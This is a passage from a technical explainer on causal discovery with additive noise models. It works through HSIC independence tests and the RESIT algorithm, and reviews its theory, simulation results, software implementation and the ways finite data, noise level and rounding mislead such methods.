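Let X and N each be 1 or −1, let Y = X + N, and suppose we observe each of the four combinations of X and N once. These combinations are the corners of the square in the earlier uniform example. Regressing Y on X gives a slope of 1, and regressing X on Y gives a slope of 1/2.

| Point | X | Y | Forward residual, Y − X | Backward residual, X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
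| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

For each variable, we set σ to the median distance between pairs of points. In the forward direction, σ is 2 for both the input and the residual, so the similarity is 1 for equal values and exp(−1) = 0.368 for different ones. Centring turns these into 0.316 and −0.316. We then multiply each of the 16 entries in the input table by the matching entry in the residual table. Eight products are 0.1 and eight are −0.1, so they sum to zero and HSIC is zero.

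In the backward direction, the median distance is 2 for Y and 1 for the residual. Measured by Y, point 1 has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.368 with points 2 and 3, and 0.018 with point 4. Its row average is 0.4385 and the overall average is 0.5612, so its centred similarity with itself is 1 − 0.4385 − 0.4385 + 0.5612 = 0.684. The other entries follow the same way.

| Pairs of points | Centred similarity of Y | Centred similarity of residuals | Product | Number of entries |
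|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1, 4–4 | 0.684 | 0.193 | 0.132 | 2 |
| 2–2, 3–3 | 0.193 | 0.684 | 0.132 | 2 |
| 1–2, 1–3, 2–4, 3–4 | −0.193 | −0.193 | 0.037 | 8 |
| 1–4 | −0.297 | 0.193 | −0.058 | 2 |
| 2–3 | 0.193 | −0.297 | −0.058 | 2 |

The products add up to 0.598, and dividing by (4 − 1)² gives an HSIC of 0.066. As in the uniform example, the covariance between Y and the backward residual is zero. But HSIC is smaller in the forward direction, so the procedure correctly identifies X as the cause.

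### The p-value and the kernel width

To interpret an HSIC of 0.066, we need to know how large HSIC tends to be when the variables are independent. We can find out by repeatedly shuffling the residuals among the observations, which destroys any link with the input, and recomputing HSIC each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. With only four points, the 24 possible shuffles give an average of 0.114 and none gives less than 0.066, so the p-value is 1 and there is no evidence of dependence. If we observed each of the four points 25 times, the forward HSIC would still be zero, but this HSIC would be 0.038 while the shuffles would average 0.002, and the test would firmly reject independence.

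Shuffling is slow because each computation of HSIC involves all n² pairs. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (2008), Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues derived the large-sample distribution of HSIC times the sample size when the variables are independent. Peters and colleagues approximated this distribution with a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. They used the p-value as their measure of dependence, with a larger p-value meaning weaker dependence.

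The width σ affects what the test can detect. If σ is much smaller than the distances between observations, each observation resembles only itself, and shuffling the residuals barely changes HSIC. If σ is very large, HSIC becomes nearly proportional to the squared covariance and misses the dependence in the four-point example. The median distance avoids both extremes and adapts to the units of measurement. But it is a rule of thumb, and *Least-Squares Independence Regression for Non-Linear Causal Inference under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2011) warns that it does not always perform well. The HSIC gamma test in the R package kpcalg instead has a default width of 1 whatever the data, according to its R Documentation page. With altitudes in metres, that width would make two stations that differ by 10 metres in altitude look completely dissimilar.

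### A regression that minimizes dependence

For the early form of the algorithm, Mooij and colleagues proposed a regression method that minimizes the HSIC between the residuals and the input, with a penalty on complicated curves. Ordinary least squares instead minimizes the sum of squared residuals, which suits Gaussian noise.

They illustrated the difference with 300 observations of Y = X² + N, where X was uniform between −1 and 1. When N was Gaussian, the residuals from the new method, least squares and Gaussian process regression all passed the independence test, with p-values between 0.66 and 0.96. When N followed a lopsided exponential distribution, the p-value was 0.55 for the new method but only 0.0010 for least squares and 0.0028 for Gaussian process regression. At the 1% level, an analyst using either standard method would have rejected the correct model. The new method's high p-value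 is weaker evidence than it appears, since the method minimizes the quantity that the test measures. Its optimization problem can also have many local solutions. Peters and colleagues returned to standard regressions.

Mooij and colleagues also tried the method on eight real pairs of variables from a 2008 competition. The results depended on the decision rule. Choosing the direction with the larger p-value gave six correct answers and one wrong one, and in the remaining pair both p-values were too small to compare. They suspected that overfitting caused the wrong answer. If we instead require one direction to pass at the 1% level and the other to fail, only four pairs get an answer, all correct. Of the other four pairs, two passed in both directions and two failed in both. Gaussian process regression, with the larger p-value as the rule, gave five correct answers, no wrong ones and three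 ties. Eight pairs are far too few to rank the methods. Peters and colleagues later tested the two-variable procedure on 86 pairs, where it did better than chance.

### Finding sinks among several variables

With several variables, an ANM has one equation for each:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(parents of Xⱼ) + Nⱼ.

In an additive noise model, a variable's parents are its direct causes, and the noise terms are all independent of one another. Hoyer and colleagues tested every possible DAG against such a model. RESIT instead looks for a sink, a variable that causes none of the others.

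A sink has no effects, so its noise enters no other variable. If we regress the sink on all the others, the residual is its own noise, which is independent of them. If we instead regress a variable that has effects, those effects are among the predictors. The regression then runs partly from effect to cause, and its residuals usually depend on the predictors.

Phase 1 of RESIT uses this difference to find a causal order:

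1. Regress each remaining variable on all the other remaining variables.
2. Measure the dependence between each set of residuals and the predictors as a group.
3. Take the variable with the weakest dependence as a sink. Put it at the end of the order, record all the remaining variables as its provisional parents, and remove it.
4. Repeat until one variable is left.

The result is a graph in which every variable has an arrow to every variable later in the order. Most of these arrows may be unnecessary, and phase 2 tries to delete those that are. For each variable and each provisional parent, it regresses the variable on its other provisional parents. If the residuals are independent of all the variables earlier in the order, including the parent under test, the algorithm deletes that parent's arrow. If the parent is a real cause, its influence remains in the residuals and the arrow stays.

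### A chain of three variables

Suppose the true graph is A → B → C, with B = A² + N_B and C = B² + N_C. Let A, N_B and N_C be independent Gaussians with mean zero, with N_C small. Independence tests alone cannot distinguish this chain from C → B → A or A ← B → C. We can apply RESIT to the exact distribution, as if we had unlimited data.

| Round | Regression | Residual | Independent of the predictors? |
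|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A on B and C | A itself | No |
| 1 | B on A and C | Two clusters when A = 0 and C is large | No |
| 1 | C on A and B | N_C | Yes |
| 2 | A on B | A itself | No |
| 2 | B on A | N_B | Yes |

Regressing A on B and C fails the same way as the backward regression in the earlier example, Y = X² + N. The prediction for A is always zero, so the residual is A itself, whose typical size grows with B.

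The regression of B on A and C has a similar problem. When A = 0, B is equally likely to be positive or negative. If C is about 4, B must be close to 2 or −2, and if C is about 1, B must be close to 1 or −1. The regression predicts zero in both cases, so the spread of the residuals depends on C.

Only the regression of C leaves independent residuals, so RESIT removes C as a sink. In round 2 it removes B, so the order is A, B, C and the provisional arrows are A → B, A → C and B → C.

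Phase 2 first tests A → B. Without A, B has no predictors, so the residual is B minus its average. This residual depends on A, so RESIT keeps the arrow. To test A → C, RESIT regresses C on B alone. The residual is N_C, which is independent of both A and B, so RESIT deletes the arrow. When it then tests B → C, C has no predictors left, and the residual is C minus its average. This depends on B, so RESIT keeps the arrow. The resulting graph is A → B → C.

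With three variables, the procedure takes five regressions in phase 1 and three in phase 2. With p variables it takes p² − 1 regressions in total, which is 48 for seven variables. By comparison, there are 1,138,779,265 possible DAGs with seven variables.

### The version that could stop without an answer

In the 2009 version, Mooij and colleagues set a threshold for the independence test in phase 1. If even the best sink candidate had a p-value below the threshold, the algorithm stopped and reported that no DAG was consistent with the data. Peters and colleagues removed this check because they always wanted the algorithm to return a graph. Their version takes the least dependent candidate as the sink, however strong the dependence is.

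The change made it possible to compare RESIT with algorithms that always return a graph. However, if a confounder or non-additive noise makes every candidate fail the independence test, the 2014 version still returns a graph without warning, whereas the 2009 version would probably have stopped. Users who want to detect such failures have to test the residuals of the final graph separately.

Mooij and colleagues tried their version on one simulated graph of seven variables. The functions included squares, sines, cosines and a tanh, and all the noise was uniform. From 300 observations, it recovered the graph with a few errors. They showed that a true sink passes the test but only conjectured that every other variable fails it, so they could not yet prove that the method would always succeed with unlimited data.

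### Why it is not enough to restrict each pair

The 2008 theorem covers two variables. We might hope to extend it by requiring every arrow in a larger graph to be identifiable when we look at that cause, its effect and the noise on their own. Peters and colleagues give a counterexample. In one version of it, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, N₂ and N₃ are Gaussian with variance 1, and

X₂ = X₁² + N₂ and X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + N₃.

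Consider the arrow X₂ → X₃. The function is linear and the noise is Gaussian, but X₂ is not Gaussian because it contains X₁². By the linear two-variable result, such a combination is identifiable. Now hold X₁ fixed at some value x. X₂ is then Gaussian with mean x², and X₃ is a linear function of it plus Gaussian noise. This is the Gaussian tie, and it occurs at every value of X₁. We can therefore reverse the arrow:

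X₃ = X₁ + X₁² + M₃ and X₂ = (X₁² − X₁)/2 + X₃/2 + M₂.

Here M₃ = N₂ + N₃ and M₂ = (N₂ − N₃)/2 are independent Gaussian variables with variances 2 and 1/2. Both sets of equations are ANMs that generate the same joint distribution, so no amount of data can show whether X₂ causes X₃ or X₃ causes X₂.

To exclude such cases, Peters and colleagues define a *restricted* ANM, in which every arrow from a cause to an effect must meet a condition. The condition applies to every set of variables that contains the effect's other parents and, optionally, more variables that the effect does not influence, directly or indirectly. Each such set must have at least one value at which the cause, the function and the noise form an identifiable two-variable model. For X₂ → X₃, the only possible set is X₁, and the condition fails because X₂ and X₃ have a linear Gaussian relationship at every value of X₁. The arrow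 would have met the condition if X₃ had depended on X₂ nonlinearly.

A restricted ANM is identifiable if no function is constant in any of its arguments, so that every arrow in the graph has some effect. The proof reduces the problem to two variables. If two different DAGs fitted the same distribution, some pair of variables would be joined by an arrow that points in opposite directions in the two graphs. Peters and colleagues show that we can always choose this pair so that fixing a suitable set of other variables leaves an ANM in each direction, which the restriction rules out. The argument uses additivity only in the two-variable step, so it applies to any class of models in which pairs are identifiable, including post-nonlinear models.

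The restriction is hard to check in practice, but it always holds when all the noise is Gaussian and every function is nonlinear in each of its arguments. The whole graph is then identifiable.

The requirement that every arrow has some effect is weaker than faithfulness, which algorithms based on independence tests usually assume. Faithfulness fails when influences cancel exactly, for example if X raises Z directly and lowers it by the same amount through Y. X and Z are then independent even though X causes Z, which can mislead these algorithms. The theorem for restricted ANMs allows such cancellations.

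### What the correctness theorem assumes

Peters and colleagues proved the 2009 conjecture. If a restricted ANM generated the data and every arrow has some effect, RESIT finds the correct graph. The theorem assumes infinite data, a regression method that converges to the true average curve whatever its shape, and an independence test that is always correct. Like everything in this section, it also assumes no confounders and no feedback.

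The main step shows that a variable with effects cannot be mistaken for a sink. Suppose Y has effects but its residuals are independent of all the other variables. Let Z be an effect of Y that causes none of Y's other direct effects, and fix the variables that are neither Y, Z nor consequences of Z. Then Z equals a function of Y plus independent noise, because that is how the data arose. But Y also equals a function of Z plus independent noise, because its residuals are independent of the other variables, and a restricted ANM does not allow both.

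The theorem gives no sample size at which RESIT becomes reliable. The number of tests grows only with the square of the number of variables, but each test becomes harder because it has to detect dependence between a residual and a larger group of predictors. Peters and colleagues note that this requires huge samples when the group is large. Errors in phase 1 also accumulate. If RESIT removes the wrong variable in the first round, every later regression lacks a variable it may need.

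To avoid this problem, Peters and colleagues also proposed scoring whole graphs and choosing the one with the lowest score. For each variable, they regress it on its parents, test whether the residuals are independent of the other variables' residuals, and take minus the logarithm of the p-value. The score is the sum of these numbers plus a penalty of log 5 for every arrow, so an extra arrow has to raise a p-value at least fivefold to improve the score. They could score every DAG with up to four variables, and for larger graphs they used a greedy search that changes one arrow at a time. They did not prove that either method finds the correct graph.

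### The simulations

Peters and colleagues compared these methods on random graphs with 4 or 15 variables and, on average, one arrow per variable. In the nonlinear setting, each effect was a sum of random smooth functions of its parents plus Gaussian noise. In the linear setting, the noise was strongly non-Gaussian, with heavy tails. They ran each setting 100 times at each of two sample sizes, 100 and 500 observations.

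The table gives the average structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edges on which the estimated graph differs from the true one. PC is a standard algorithm based on conditional independence tests. Random guessing draws a random DAG without using the data.

| Setting | RESIT | LiNGAM | PC | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear, 4 variables, n = 500 | 0.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
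| Nonlinear, 15 variables, n = 100 | 15.4 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 56.8 |
| Nonlinear, 15 variables, n = 500 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 13.9 | 56.1 |
| Linear, 4 variables, n = 500 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Linear, 15 variables, n = 100 | 25.2 | 11.1 | 13.0 | 57.4 |
| Linear, 15 variables, n = 500 | 51.2 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 57.6 |

On small nonlinear graphs, RESIT's result usually differs from the true graph by at most one edge. Scoring every graph did better, with a structural Hamming distance (SHD) of 0.3. PC leaves an edge undirected when independence tests cannot orient it, and each such edge counts as an error, so the comparison is a little unfair to PC. Peters and colleagues therefore also compared the Markov equivalence classes of the results, which include only what independence tests can determine. RESIT still had the lower distance, 1.0 against PC's 3.1 with 4 variables and 11.3 against 13.7 with 15.

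RESIT's advantage on 15 variables is modest. A graph with no arrows would have an average SHD of about 15, because it would miss every true arrow and make no other mistake. RESIT did no better than that with 100 observations. With 500 it reached 10.1, the best result of any method in that setting, but it still made about two errors for every three true arrows.

Oddly, RESIT gets worse with more data in the linear experiments with 15 variables. Its SHD doubles from 25.2 to 51.2, which is close to the result of random guessing, while LiNGAM's falls to 3.4. The true graphs have about 15 arrows, so RESIT must have added at least 36 false ones on average.

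RESIT's results look very different when measured by the structural intervention distance (SID), which counts the ordered pairs of variables for which the estimated graph would give the wrong effect of an intervention. Superfluous arrows do not affect the SID if they agree with the causal order, so a graph of 15 variables with every possible arrow in the right order would have an SHD of about 90 but an SID of zero. In the linear setting, RESIT's SID fell from 35.3 with 100 observations to 18.1 with 500. With 500 observations, LiNGAM had an SID of 14.2 and random guessing had 57.5. RESIT was therefore getting better at finding the causal order, but it failed to delete superfluous arrows.

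Peters and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that the pruning in phase 2 does not work perfectly, but they do not explain why more data made it worse. One possible explanation, which remains a conjecture, is that RESIT deletes an arrow only if the residuals pass an independence test. If the regression is slightly inaccurate, or if phase 1 placed an effect before its cause, the residuals may depend on earlier variables whichever arrow is being tested. The test is more likely to detect weak dependence in a larger sample, so RESIT would keep arrows that it would have deleted with less data. The heavy-tailed noise may have contributed by making the regressions less accurate. In the nonlinear setting the SHD fell with more data, so the problem doesn't always arise. P-values computed from estimated residuals can also be invalid, even when the order is right.

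It helps to judge the ordering and pruning phases separately. An analyst who trusts the order can prune the arrows with a different method, such as a standard test of whether a predictor improves the regression. Peters and colleagues called graphs with more than 20 variables a major challenge, and later algorithms were designed to handle them.

### Altitude, temperature and sunshine

Peters and colleagues also applied the methods to the 349 German weather stations, adding average sunshine duration as a third variable alongside altitude and temperature. RESIT returned a graph with the arrows altitude → temperature, altitude → sunshine and temperature → sunshine. Scoring every graph gave the same result when the regressions allowed smooth curves. LiNGAM, which assumes straight lines, made temperature the cause of altitude, and PC made both temperature and sunshine causes of altitude.

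Both arrows from altitude are clearly right. The arrow from temperature to sunshine is more doubtful. Warmth may affect sunshine by producing clouds, but Peters and colleagues expected the effect of sunshine on temperature to be stronger. The graph with the arrow from sunshine to temperature instead had the second-best score.

The model did not fit well. Testing the residuals of temperature against those of the other two variables gave a p-value of 0.012, and the same tests for altitude and sunshine gave about 0.12 each. We can calculate the graph's score from these p-values. Using base-10 logarithms, they contribute 1.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and the three arrows contribute 0.7 each, for a total of about 5.9. The best graph with linear regressions scored 103.6, so curves fit far better than lines. But a rule that required every p-value to exceed 0.05 would have rejected even the best graph. Peters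 and colleagues suggest feedback, confounding by geographical location and non-additive noise as possible reasons for the poor fit. They conclude that reasonable estimates may still be possible when the model's assumptions are not violated too strongly. The example supports this for altitude, whose place in the graph is undisputed, but it cannot show whether the arrow between temperature and sunshine is correct.

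### Software in 2026

The Python package lingam, described in *Python Package for Causal Discovery Based on LiNGAM* (Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2023), includes a maintained implementation of RESIT. The download tracker pepy.tech lists version 1.12.2 of the package, released on 16 February 2026. According to the package's reference page for RESIT, the user must supply the regression method, and the significance level for deleting arrows is 0.01 by default. The user can optionally specify which variables are known to influence others. The result is a table of zeros and ones, without estimates of effect strength. One function, meant to report p-values for the independence of the noise terms, always returns zeros for RESIT, which a user could easily mistake for strong evidence against the model.

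The documentation includes a listing of the RESIT source code. The listing lacks the prior-knowledge option, so it is probably older than the reference page and may differ from the installed version. It differs from the 2014 algorithm in three ways. It chooses the sink by the smallest HSIC instead of the largest p-value. It never deletes a variable's last remaining parent, so given only two variables, it draws an arrow between them even if they are independent. In phase 2, it tests the residuals only against the remaining parents, leaving out the one it is considering deleting.

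Leaving the parent under test out of the independence test can delete true arrows. Suppose A and B are independent causes of C, with C = f(A) + g(B) + N_C. To test the arrow A → C, the code regresses C on B, which leaves a residual of f(A) + N_C, up to a constant. This residual depends on A but not on B. The 2014 algorithm tests it against both and keeps the arrow. The code in the listing tests it only against B, so it deletes the arrow even with unlimited data. The package's version for repeated measurements over time includes the parent under test and selects sinks by p-value, as Peters and colleagues did.

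The package's RESIT tutorial shows how unstable the results can be. It applies RESIT with a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to simulated data on five variables with six true arrows. RESIT recovers the correct order and four of the arrows, but misses two and adds a false one. The tutorial then repeats the analysis on 100 random resamples of the data. The true arrow from the fourth variable to the fifth appears in 47% of them, and its reverse in 52%. No complete graph appears in more than 13%.

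*Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases* (2023) uses the name RESIT for a different procedure, a test of whether X and Y are independent given Z. The test regresses both X and Y on Z and checks whether the two sets of residuals depend on each other. It does not give a causal direction. *Kernel-based independence tests for causal structure learning on functional data* (2023) uses the name in the causal sense, for variables that are whole curves, such as a temperature record over a year. Its version fits each candidate graph and accepts it if a joint test finds no dependence among all the residuals, rather than searching for sinks.

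## How finite data mislead the regression and the test

The theorem that RESIT finds the right graph assumes a perfect regression and a perfect independence test. A finite sample provides neither, and errors in the regression carry over into the test. If f̂ is the estimated curve, the residual in the forward direction is

Y − f̂(X) = N + (f(X) − f̂(X)).

The term in brackets is the regression error, which is a function of the cause X. The estimated residual can therefore depend on X even though the noise N does not.

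### A straight line fitted to a slight curve

Suppose Y = X + cX² + N, where X and N are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and c is small. The direction is identifiable because the function is curved. If we fit a straight line, least squares gives Y = X + c, and the forward residual is N + c(X² − 1).

With c = 0.1, the average residual is −0.1 when X is 0 and 0.3 when X is 2 or −2. The bend accounts for only 2% of the residual's variance, and the correlation between the residual and X² is 0.14. In a sample of 100, that correlation could easily be chance. In a sample of 1,000, it is more than four standard errors from zero, so a good test would reject the true model. More data makes this mistake more likely, because the test becomes more sensitive but a straight line still can't fit the bend.

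Comparing the two directions does not help either. The table shows the approximate mutual information between predictor and residual with unlimited data. Mutual information is zero only if the two variables are independent.

| Regression | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | c² | c²/4 |
| True average curve | 0 | c²/8 |

When both regressions fit straight lines, the dependence is four times as strong in the forward direction, so the comparison picks the wrong cause. HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence, gives the same ratios with kernel widths set by the median distance. With the true curves, the comparison is correct, but the asymmetry it relies on is only an eighth of the dependence created by the forward straight-line fit. Even with an exact backward curve, the comparison is correct only if the forward regression captures at least seven eighths of the bend's variance.

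The test can still fail when the class of functions is flexible enough to include the true relationships. *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases* describes a simulation with 250 observations, 500 predictors and linear relationships. Two methods were used to fit linear models, and a test then checked whether the residuals were correlated. With the LASSO, which favours models with few predictors, the test's false rejection rate stayed closer to the intended 10%. With a method that chose the smallest coefficients overall, the test was invalid in most runs. This test concerns conditional independence rather than causal direction, but it shares RESIT's weakness of treating estimated residuals as if they were the true ones.

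### Comparing two scores without a threshold

A good regression makes the estimated residuals close to the true ones, but this does not guarantee that they are independent of the input. *Consistency of Causal Inference under the Additive Noise Model* (Kpotufe, Sgouritsa and colleagues, 2013) points out that even when one variable is independent of A, another variable arbitrarily close to it can depend on A. For example, if B is independent of A, then B + 0.001A depends on A.

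The usual rejection threshold for an independence test may therefore be too strict for residuals. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theory for choosing a better one, so they assumed that the data satisfy an ANM in exactly one direction, which let them choose the direction with the lower HSIC without a threshold. Later researchers have corrected independence tests for the estimation error.

Under this assumption they proved that the comparison is consistent, meaning that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the sample grows. The kernel must be fixed in advance and satisfy some mild conditions, which the Gaussian kernel does. The regression must also be "suitable" in both directions, meaning that the expected mean squared difference between the estimated and true average curves, at the points where we compute the residuals, shrinks to zero.

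The main step of the proof shows that if regression error changes the residuals by a root-mean-square amount e, HSIC changes by at most a constant times e. With a suitable regression, e shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so the estimated HSIC approaches the HSIC of the true residuals. That limit is zero in the direction that satisfies the ANM and positive in the other, so the correct direction eventually has the lower estimate.

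The argument holds only if exactly one direction satisfies an ANM. If both do, both limits are zero and estimation error determines which value is lower. If neither does, both limits are positive, and the theorem does not imply that the true direction has the lower one.

The theorem does not give a useful sample size. For a Gaussian kernel of width 1, the constant in the proof is about 27. In the earlier example with four distinct points, each observed 25 times, the HSIC values of the two directions differed by 0.038. To guarantee that regression error changes HSIC by less than this, e would have to be below about 0.0014. The bound used in the proof also requires about 200,000 observations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that sampling error moves the estimated HSIC no more than 0.01 from its true value. These are worst-case figures, and simulations often succeed with a few hundred observations.

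The proof also leaves out some common choices. It covers the HSIC value but not its p-value, which Peters and colleagues used in RESIT. It doesn't cover kernel widths set by the median distance either, because these depend on the data.

### A score based on entropy

Kpotufe and colleagues studied a comparison that uses differential entropy instead of measuring dependence directly. Differential entropy, written H, measures how spread out a continuous variable is on a logarithmic scale. Let R_Y be the residual Y − f(X), R_X the residual X − g(Y), and I the mutual information.

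The entropy of the pair (X, Y) is H(X) plus the entropy that Y still has once we know X. For a known X, subtracting f(X) only shifts Y, which does not change its entropy. The remaining entropy of Y is therefore that of R_Y given X, which equals H(R_Y) − I(R_Y, X). This gives

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(R_Y) − I(R_Y, X).

Starting from Y instead gives

H(X, Y) = H(Y) + H(R_X) − I(R_X, Y).

Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging, we get

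[H(Y) + H(R_X)] − [H(X) + H(R_Y)] = I(R_X, Y) − I(R_Y, X).

The identity holds for any functions f and g. If an identifiable ANM runs from X to Y and f is the true function, I(R_Y, X) is zero and I(R_X, Y) is positive. The sum H(X) + H(R_Y) is then smaller than H(Y) + H(R_X), so the rule is to choose the direction with the smaller sum. This requires only the entropies of single variables, which take less computation to estimate than joint dependence.

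Kpotufe and colleagues proved that this rule is consistent if one half of the data is used to fit the regressions and the other half to estimate the entropies of the residuals. They assumed that the function and its slope are bounded, that the cause has a limited range, and that the density of the noise falls at least as fast as an inverse power of the distance from zero. In their simulations, the method did better when the noise had lighter tails. They did not derive a rate of convergence and doubted that a general one exists. Even if the forward curve is smooth, the backward average curve may have jumps, and regression can then converge arbitrarily slowly.

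### When the Gaussian score picks the wrong cause

Among all distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, ½ log(2πe · variance). If the cause and the noise are both Gaussian, the forward sum of entropies equals the value that this formula gives. The backward sum is at most the value that the formula gives for Y and R_X. For an identifiable model it follows that

log Var(X) + log Var(R_Y) < log Var(Y) + log Var(R_X).

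The Gaussian score therefore chooses the direction with the smaller sum of log variances. If we first rescale X and Y to the same variance, this is the direction in which the regression explains more of the variance. Unlike an independence test, the score depends only on the size of the residuals.

Schultheiss and Bühlmann (2022), in *On the pitfalls of Gaussian likelihood scoring for causal discovery*, showed that Gaussian scoring can go wrong when the distributions are not Gaussian. Suppose the true relationship is linear. If we fit straight lines in both directions, the two sums are always equal. If we allow curves, the forward regression does not improve, because the average of Y given X is already a straight line. The backward regression improves whenever the average of X given Y is curved, which is usual for non-Gaussian variables. The score then prefers the wrong direction, and more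 data makes this error more certain. They also proved a version of this result for any number of variables.

They analyzed Y = βX + N with X and N uniform on [−1, 1]. When β is 1 or −1, the mean of X given Y is a straight line in Y, and the score is equal in both directions. For any other non-zero β, the score gives the wrong cause. The error is largest when |β| is 3 or 1/3, where the product of the two variances is about 7% smaller in the backward direction than in the forward one.

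A slight curve in the true function does not always correct this. Schultheiss and Bühlmann also calculated the score for a Gaussian cause and uniform noise when the effect depends on a power of the cause. For one strength of effect, the score favoured the wrong direction most strongly at a power of about 1.32, rather than at 1, the linear case. The score is more reliable when the function turns back on itself. If the function and the distribution of the cause are both symmetric around zero, as in the earlier example Y = X² + N, the backward regression curve is flat and explains none of the variance in X, so the score picks the right cause whatever the noise distribution.

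Two real datasets in which temperature is the effect show the same pattern. In one, the cause was the day of the year, from April to September, and temperature rose and then fell. The score gave the right direction, with a product of variances 1.48 times as large backward as forward. In the other, the cause was solar radiation, and the relationship was nearly a rising line. The ratio was 0.91, so the score gave the wrong direction. It was also wrong, but only narrowly, when Schultheiss and Bühlmann used just the first 183 days of the day-of-year data, where the ratio was 0.99. Comparing the dependence of the residuals gave the right direction for both datasets, even though independence tests rejected an ANM in both directions.

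### Too little noise and too much

The amount of noise also affects how much information a sample contains about the causal direction. *Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* reports experiments on the models Y = X + N and Y = X³ + N, with the cause and the noise each drawn from a Gaussian, uniform or Laplace distribution. The scale of the noise ranged from 0.01 to 100 times that of the cause. Each setting had 100 trials of 1,000 observations, 800 for the regression and 200 for measuring dependence. The method always chose the direction with the lower score, which was computed with one of six measures of dependence or one of six estimators of entropy.

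The table gives the lowest and highest noise scales at which HSIC chose correctly in at least 90% of trials.

| Cause and noise | Y = X + N | Y = X³ + N |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian and Gaussian | Never | 0.09 to 68 |
| Uniform and uniform | 0.18 to 6 | 0.05 to 6 |
| Uniform and Gaussian | 0.21 to 1 | 0.04 to 3 |
| Laplace and Laplace | 0.30 to 5 | 0.05 to 100 |

Outside these ranges, accuracy often fell towards 50%, which is chance level. With uniform variables and a linear function, most of the measures were at about that level once the noise scale passed 50.

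The linear model with uniform variables shows why both extremes fail. Let Y = X + N, with X uniform on [−1, 1] and N uniform on [−s, s]. If s is small, then for most values of Y the possible values of X form an interval of length 2s centred on Y, so the backward residual looks like independent noise. The interval is shorter only when |Y| > 1 − s, which is true for a share s of the observations. If s = 0.01, only about two of the 200 test observations give any evidence of the direction.

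If s is large, Y is nearly a copy of the noise. For most values of Y, X can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so X and Y look independent and the regression can find hardly any function. The informative share is now 1/s. This agrees well with the experiments, where HSIC reached 90% accuracy for noise scales between 0.18 and 6. The informative share is about 18% at the lower end of that range and 17% at the upper end.

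For the cubic models, the size of the signal explains much of the difference between distributions. The signal is the cubed cause, and its standard deviation is 0.38 for a uniform cause and 27 for a Laplace cause. At a noise scale of 100, the noise is about 150 times as large as the signal when both cause and noise are uniform, but only about five times as large when both are Laplace.

Several entropy estimators stayed above 90% accuracy at nearly every noise scale in all the cubic models. But these experiments used linear regression after transforming the variables to suit the cubic function, so the method did not have to learn the shape of the curve. In practice it usually has to, and when the noise is low, errors in the fitted curve can be larger than the noise itself. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the regression is typically off by 0.02, the residuals are mostly regression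 error.

Some methods rely on low noise instead. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (Hlaváčková-Schindler and Marsela, 2025) fits smooth curves made of cubic pieces in both directions and chooses the direction in which the curve and the residuals together take fewer bits to describe. The paper does not assume Gaussian noise and presents its method as a way around the pitfalls of likelihood scores, but it still measures fit by the logarithm of the mean squared residual. Its proof also lets the noise shrink in proportion to 1/n as the sample size n grows, so it does not show that more data would correct a wrong answer at a constant noise level.

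### Splitting the data or using it twice

An analyst can fit the curves on one part of the data and measure dependence on the rest, or use all the data for both steps. Splitting the data protects against overfitting, which in the extreme case produces curves that pass through every observation. The residuals are then zero in both directions, so comparing them gives no evidence about which direction is causal.

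Splitting also makes the HSIC theorem easier to apply, because we can then use any regression method that predicts new observations well in the limit. If we reuse the data, the estimated curve must also approach the true one at the points used to fit it, and good prediction of new observations doesn't guarantee this. Mooij and colleagues give a counterexample that adds a spike of height 1 to a good estimate at every training point. Sufficiently narrow spikes hardly affect predictions for new observations, but they make the curve wrong by about 1 at every point where we would compute a residual.

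Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step. Kpotufe and colleagues compared splitting the data with reusing it for both steps, on simulated data with a cubic function. When the regression was too flexible, the results varied widely with reused data but were stable with split data. When they tuned the flexibility by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out observations, reusing the data worked better.

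*The Effect of Noise Level on Causal Identification with Additive Noise Models* (Kap, 2021) repeated the noise experiments with all 1,000 observations in both steps, and accuracy improved overall. With uniform variables and a linear function, the range of noise levels at which HSIC reached 90% accuracy widened from 0.18–6 to 0.06–16. But the comparison favours reusing the data, because the dependence measure had 1,000 observations instead of 200 and a straight line fitted to 1,000 points can hardly overfit. The result therefore does not show that reuse is safe with a flexible regression.

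### Rounded measurements

Rounding can ruin an entropy score. Many entropy estimators sort the observations and average the logarithms of the gaps between neighbours, because a spread-out variable has larger gaps. If two values are equal, the gap is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. If 349 temperatures span 15 degrees and are recorded to a tenth of a degree, they can take only 151 different values, so at least 198 of the 348 gaps are zero.

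There is no simple fix for repeated values. Mooij and colleagues tried an estimator that drops them, and on real data it did worse than chance. Another estimator, based on the distance to the third-nearest neighbour, returned minus infinity in both directions for most of the datasets, so it could not choose between them. Adding a tiny amount of random noise breaks the ties, but the answer then depends on the size of the noise. A gap of 10⁻⁹ contributes about −21 to the average, compared with −2.3 for a gap of 0.1. If X is recorded more coarsely than Y, these tiny gaps can make H(X) very low and X look like the cause, whatever the true direction.

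HSIC is much less sensitive to rounding. Two temperatures that round to the same value were already close, so rounding only raises their kernel similarity from slightly below 1 to exactly 1. The accuracy of the HSIC methods changed little when Mooij and colleagues made their real data coarser, spread out the repeated values, or added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁹. One entropy estimator, which uses a variable's power spectrum instead of the gaps between its values, was also fairly robust.

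### Independence from many variables at once

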